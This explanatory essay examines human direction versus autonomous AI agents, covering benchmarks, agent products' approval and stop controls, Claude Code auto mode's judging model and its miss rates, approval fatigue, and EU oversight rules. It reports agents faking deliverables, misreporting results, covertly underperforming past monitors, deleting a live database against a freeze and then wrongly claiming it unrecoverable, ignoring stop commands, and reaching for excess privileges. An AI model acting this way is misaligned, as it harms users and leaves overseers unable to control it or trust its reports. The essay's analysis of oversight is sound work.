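The summer figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

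Better models account for only part of the rise, because the software around them also improved. In the summer tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. A person directing the project would have done much of what the second agent did, so software can evidently provide some of the value of human direction.

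But the AI judges the center tried could not replace the human reviewers. They overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. Only someone who opened the model itself could discover this, so a client who relied on the pictures would have paid for work the agent hadn't done.

Nobody answers the agent's questions or comments on a draft during the index's tests, so the index can't show whether Fable 5.2 would have passed more often with a person directing the work. At Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3%, a client who commissions ten such projects can expect about four to be acceptable, and has to work out which ones they are.

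*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiment to run next, a skill that many people expected to stay human for longer. The model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

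This evidence suggests that a researcher who insisted on approving every experiment would mostly hinder the work, at least on tasks of this kind. But TasteVal's participants did not choose their tasks, so it measures how efficiently someone pursues a research question but not whether they can pick one worth asking. Its experts also had to work through the same coding agent, which may have suited them less well than their usual methods.

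Agents have done less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix the remaining faults before anyone could use the work.

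In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A researcher who saw the first few runs come back empty would probably have fixed the limit quickly. Someone who received only the finished report might have believed the finding.

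Epoch also removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest leading models, met the standard for an employee.

### What the tests reward

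The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each model completes. It then fits a curve for each model. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how long people take, not how long the agent runs.

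A long horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the agent alone for that long. With *β* set at 1 for simplicity, the curve for a model with a four-hour horizon gives a success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, and 99% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes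 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, a project's length doesn't predict whether an agent will fail at it.

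The horizon measure also ignores joint work between people and AI, as Thinking Machines points out. A model gets no credit for stopping to ask whether two customers named Smith are the same person, so developers who train towards such a measure have little reason to teach models when to ask. *CowPilot* and *Collaborative Gym* both compared joint work with an agent working alone, so Thinking Machines is too pessimistic when it says that a laboratory alone can't measure joint work and that each organisation has to judge whether AI sharpens its own thinking. Researchers could repeat those comparisons with current models. Until they do, the evidence that people and AI do better together will remain much older than the evidence that agents do well alone.

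Success on these tests may also not carry over to all work because METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Understanding AI points out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well when a program can check the answer and poorly when success is hard to define or slow to appear.

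In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon with much longer tasks and some that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on verifiable work continued exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

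TasteVal seems to contradict this, since its tasks are open-ended and the model beat the experts. The difference may be partly that TasteVal could still score its open-ended tasks by counting the computing power each participant used to make progress. TASTE, a separate benchmark built by Anthropic, has no such measure. It tests whether a model can pick which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, using 92 pairs. The best model at the time matched the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) found no improvement in newer models.

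The gap between people and models on TASTE is less impressive than it looks, because the experts' first opinions matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only after discussion and the removal of judgements the experts felt unsure about. On questions like these, a person's direction may bring the work closer to what she wants without making it better by anyone else's standard.

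Better tests of joint work are possible. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues for studying single, long, realistic projects in detail, with people allowed to step in. Such a study could record what each intervention changed, which a success rate can't show. However, a handful of projects would provide little evidence of how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

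### Where direction adds quality, and where it adds delay

A person's direction slows the work without improving it when the goal is fully stated, a program can check the result and the AI is already better at the task than she is. If she also overrules the AI, she makes the work worse. Formatting phone numbers meets these conditions, as does much programming with thorough tests. Epoch's basic charts come close, since a person can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable and ask for another if it isn't.

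Direction still improves the work when the person knows something the agent doesn't and wouldn't think to ask about, as with the Smiths or the traveller's tastes. It also helps when an early mistake spoils everything after it, as the text allowance did in Epoch's pilot experiment. In that case, a brief check at the right moment helps more than a long review at the end, and nobody has to watch the whole run.

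The work that benefits most from human judgement is often the hardest to check afterwards. A program's owner knows at once if it fails its tests, but she may not find out for a year that a research plan or a strategy is poor, and a fluent report can hide the weakness in the meantime. Delegating this kind of work to an AI lowers its quality and also weakens her oversight of the result. This is the strongest argument for human direction, and it holds even if AI does other work well.

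The boundary between work an agent can do alone and work that needs a person is moving quickly. An agent that finished one freelance project in forty in October 2025 would have needed a person for nearly all of them, while one that finishes two in five needs a person for a smaller and different set of projects. A product that fixes the division of labour when it ships will soon prompt users for help the agent doesn't need, and they will learn to click through the prompts.

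A firm can find out where a person's review improves the work by checking which of the manager's corrections were right. If she changed 40 of the system's merges last month and 30 of those changes were mistakes, she should stop reviewing merges of that kind. She should still approve invoices before they go out, because she can't take back one sent to the wrong customer.

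## Agents in use: what products, usage data and incidents show

Many agents on the market already follow a rule much like the one for invoices. They work alone on routine steps and ask before taking actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a browser agent that should ask for approval before it submits an order or sends an email, and that hands the browser to the user when a site requires a password or card number. Users of its successor, ChatGPT agent, could also interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

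*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such features in 22 systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to be interactive and open to the public, work in several steps, and use tools or take actions. The paper sorts these features into six patterns that a regulator could require.

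| Pattern | What the user gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent, or to take over its browser or one of its steps | The agent may halt halfway through an action |
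| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent works only under her direct supervision and records less of the screen | She can be present without paying attention |
| Custom rules | She sets when the agent must ask | The agent may misread a vague rule, or nudge her towards approving |
| Editable memory | She can correct or delete what the agent has stored about her | Developers can bury the option in a settings menu |
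| Visible sandbox | She sees that the agent is confined, and whether the confinement is holding | A poor measure can make a leaking sandbox look healthy |

Undo isn't one of the six. Feng and colleagues mention it only as a problem that developers have to solve when a user interrupts an agent or takes over from it. They don't claim that their list is complete, but undo is probably missing because a company can add a pause button to its own product but can't recall an email or reverse a payment in somebody else's system.

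They suggest that regulators start with the patterns developers have the least reason to add. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few show the state of the sandbox.

### Agents that work while nobody is watching

In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI both released agents that keep working between conversations. A live view is of little use while the user is asleep, so oversight of these agents relies more on rules set beforehand and records read afterwards.

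Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a separate virtual computer for each user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Muse requests approval before it sends an email or buys something, and the user chooses which apps it can access and whether it can send email or only read it. A second system, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user.

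An owner can stop Muse by cutting off its access to a service at any time. Meta's announcement does not mention a pause button. Purchases made through the payment service Link come with no-fee returns and, for eligible items, a return guarantee, but there is no similar way to undo an email the user did not want sent.

OpenAI's dots come with more explicit controls. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a dot does on its own and can review its work, redirect it, and pause it whenever they like. The company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced their extension to Plus subscribers worldwide in December, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks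 earlier. It reads the shop's price-match policy but starts a refund request only after the owner approves.

OpenAI gives organisations a similar choice for the apps they connect to ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) release notes list settings that include "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". The default is "Important actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking but requires it to ask before an action that could have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse.

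With both products, the user sees a small share of the agent's decisions in advance, and software largely determines which ones. The companies' interests may also affect which decisions the user sees. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so it would lose its cut whenever an approval request puts someone off a purchase.

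The user also needs the record to be true. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. If ordinary software kept the log, it would list the emails whatever the model claimed. But the log would not reveal poor work, which can consist entirely of actions the user allows. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

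### What users do with the controls

The best public data on how people use an agent's controls comes from Anthropic's studies of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code's users have far more practice than most volunteers in an experiment. They now spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's first large study, from February. Claude Code then required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn the requests off. New users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions.

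Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (the work that follows a single user message), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research. The median turn lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, rising smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were learning to trust models that were already capable of more.

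In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that people stop reviewing every action and intervene when they need to. An experienced manager supervises a good employee in much the same way. The Decoder was less impressed by the same figures and wrote that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The pessimistic interpretation is that people get bored of the requests and stop reading them. Anthropic's later figures fit this well. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

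Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Nor does the rise in interruptions prove vigilance, because users who approve each step can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt. At a 3% refusal rate, a turn with three requests has about a 9% chance of including at least one refusal, if refusals are independent, which matches the experienced users' interruption rate. People who switch to automatic approval may therefore intervene about as often as before, by interrupting instead of refusing. Anthropic's figures also don't show whether a user intervened because she spotted a dangerous command or because she thought of a better idea.

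Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that each interpretation is right about a different kind of decision. Some of those rejections come from people changing their minds about what they want, but users wouldn't reject that many without reading them. A plan is short, arrives once and deals with things the user has opinions about, unlike the fortieth shell command they are asked to approve in an afternoon.

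Another weakness of the figures on experience is that users choose their own settings and tasks. Automatic approval includes both an office manager who sensibly lets an agent run freely on a copy of her customer table and one who unwisely does the same on the billing system. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. To find out whether these users step in at the right moments, Anthropic would have to count the harmful runs that nobody interrupted.

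### A second model as the approver

Anthropic responded to the 97% figure by no longer asking people for most approvals. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it began extending the mode to most of its other apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out how it works. Each action passes through up to three filters:

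1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as does anything the user has specifically allowed.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually review and reverse them with version control.
3. A separate model judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

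The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the judging model to a bad decision. If the judging model blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

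The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue so far, as the shorter experiments on approval couldn't test for it. Part of the drop may have a different explanation, because people who reach 50 requests sooner may also be people who click faster. Still, the 30% of harmful actions that the tired reviewer caught in the earlier example of 400 actions now looks too high.

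In Anthropic's counts, people refused only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The test put people at a disadvantage in some ways. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and the commands were ones a model can recognise as dangerous without knowing anything about the user. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in finding that approval requests are useless. Its analysis of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose the approval mode themselves and another model did the grading. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

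Anthropic also reported that an earlier version of the judge let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If those rates held for the 400 actions, auto mode would on average miss 0.34 of the two harmful ones and wrongly block one or two harmless ones. An attentive reviewer would miss 0.2, and a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would miss 1.7. Anthropic writes that auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

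Most of the judge's mistakes concerned consent. It usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the version history they share with colleagues. The office manager's request to tidy the table and remove duplicates is just as vague.

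If the manager's table is a file in the project folder, merging the two Smiths is an ordinary edit, which auto mode allows at the second filter without consulting the judge. Auto mode guards against deleted databases and leaked passwords, but not against mistakes that only the manager could recognise, the mistakes that most worry advocates of human direction.

The new default will also make later usage data harder to interpret, because many users who don't approve actions will have just left the setting alone. Before August, users had to decide to stop approving actions.

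### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He described what he wanted in a chat, and the agent wrote and ran the code and managed the database. It could also run commands on the live app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

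After about nine days, Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran database commands anyway, without first asking him, and wiped the records. He learned what had happened from the agent's account, which he posted as screenshots. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This explains very little, since a model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour without having access to the cause.

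The agent then told Lemkin that the data was impossible to restore. He tried Replit's rollback feature himself, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with fictional people, although he had told it repeatedly not to invent data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

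Lemkin had worked closely with the agent for days, checking what it produced and arguing with it. But his freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and no software enforced it, so it could stop the agent only if the agent obeyed. Undo worked because it didn't depend on the agent, though Lemkin nearly didn't use it because he believed what the agent told him.

A good human-directed design would probably have prevented the deletion. If the interface had held every database change until Lemkin accepted it, he would presumably have refused them all during a freeze. On an ordinary day he might have approved the deletion by mistake, because a destructive database command can be one line long and look like routine maintenance, and someone who builds software by chatting may not realise that it would empty the tables. He would have needed an interface that showed him 1,206 records were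 about to be deleted, and advocates of human direction do want displays of that kind.

Replit's separation of the test and live databases would also have prevented the deletion, and more reliably, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't wipe the live database even if nobody is paying attention. This works equally well when a job is fully delegated, so the case is better evidence for restricting what an agent can reach than for steering it throughout.

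### A stop command the agent ignored

In a second incident, in February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. OpenClaw is open-source software that people usually run on their own computers. Waxell's *Why AI Agents Bypass Human Approval* recounts that the agent deleted hundreds of her emails while she sent it stop commands from her phone. Yue wrote afterwards that she had to run to the computer to stop it. According to her, the inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation to save space and lost her instruction to wait.

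Her stop commands were messages to the model, which could fail to follow them, just as Replit's agent had failed to follow Lemkin's freeze. She stopped the agent with a control on the machine itself. An ordinary email program would have avoided the problem, because it deletes only what its user selects, but she would have had to sort the inbox herself.

Both stories became famous because the victims were well known and posted screenshots. Nobody knows how many agents ran on live databases or inboxes that month without trouble, or how many did damage that their owners never noticed or didn't disclose. The incidents show which safeguards failed, but without those numbers they can't show how often agents fail, or whether they fail more often than people who do the same work by hand.

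Reports of prevented incidents have the same limitation as Anthropic's usage figures, because the company chooses which ones to publish. In one example it chose, a staff member asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch.

### The EU's oversight duty

Regulators could require some of these safeguards by law, and the European Union has begun to. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

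- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list is close to seeing, understanding, stopping and undoing, plus a warning about attention. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent could comply as well as a human-directed interface if its stop button works and its user can follow what it does. An agent that took stop commands only as chat messages would have trouble meeting the last item on the list.

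The duty applies only to certain uses. It doesn't cover cleaning a customer table, but it would cover the same firm using the same agent to rank job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

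Deciding what "effectively" means will be the hard part. Even if an interface has a log, an approval request and a stop button, which is everything an inspector might look for, its users could still approve 95% of dangerous commands by the end of a long session. Feng and colleagues want policymakers to prepare independent evaluators who can check that a required feature works as expected. They also want policymakers to measure the feature's effect on users, since earlier rules against manipulative web design sometimes backfired. Anthropic's experiment offers a simple way to measure this effect. An evaluator could insert one dangerous request into an ordinary working session and count how many people refuse it.
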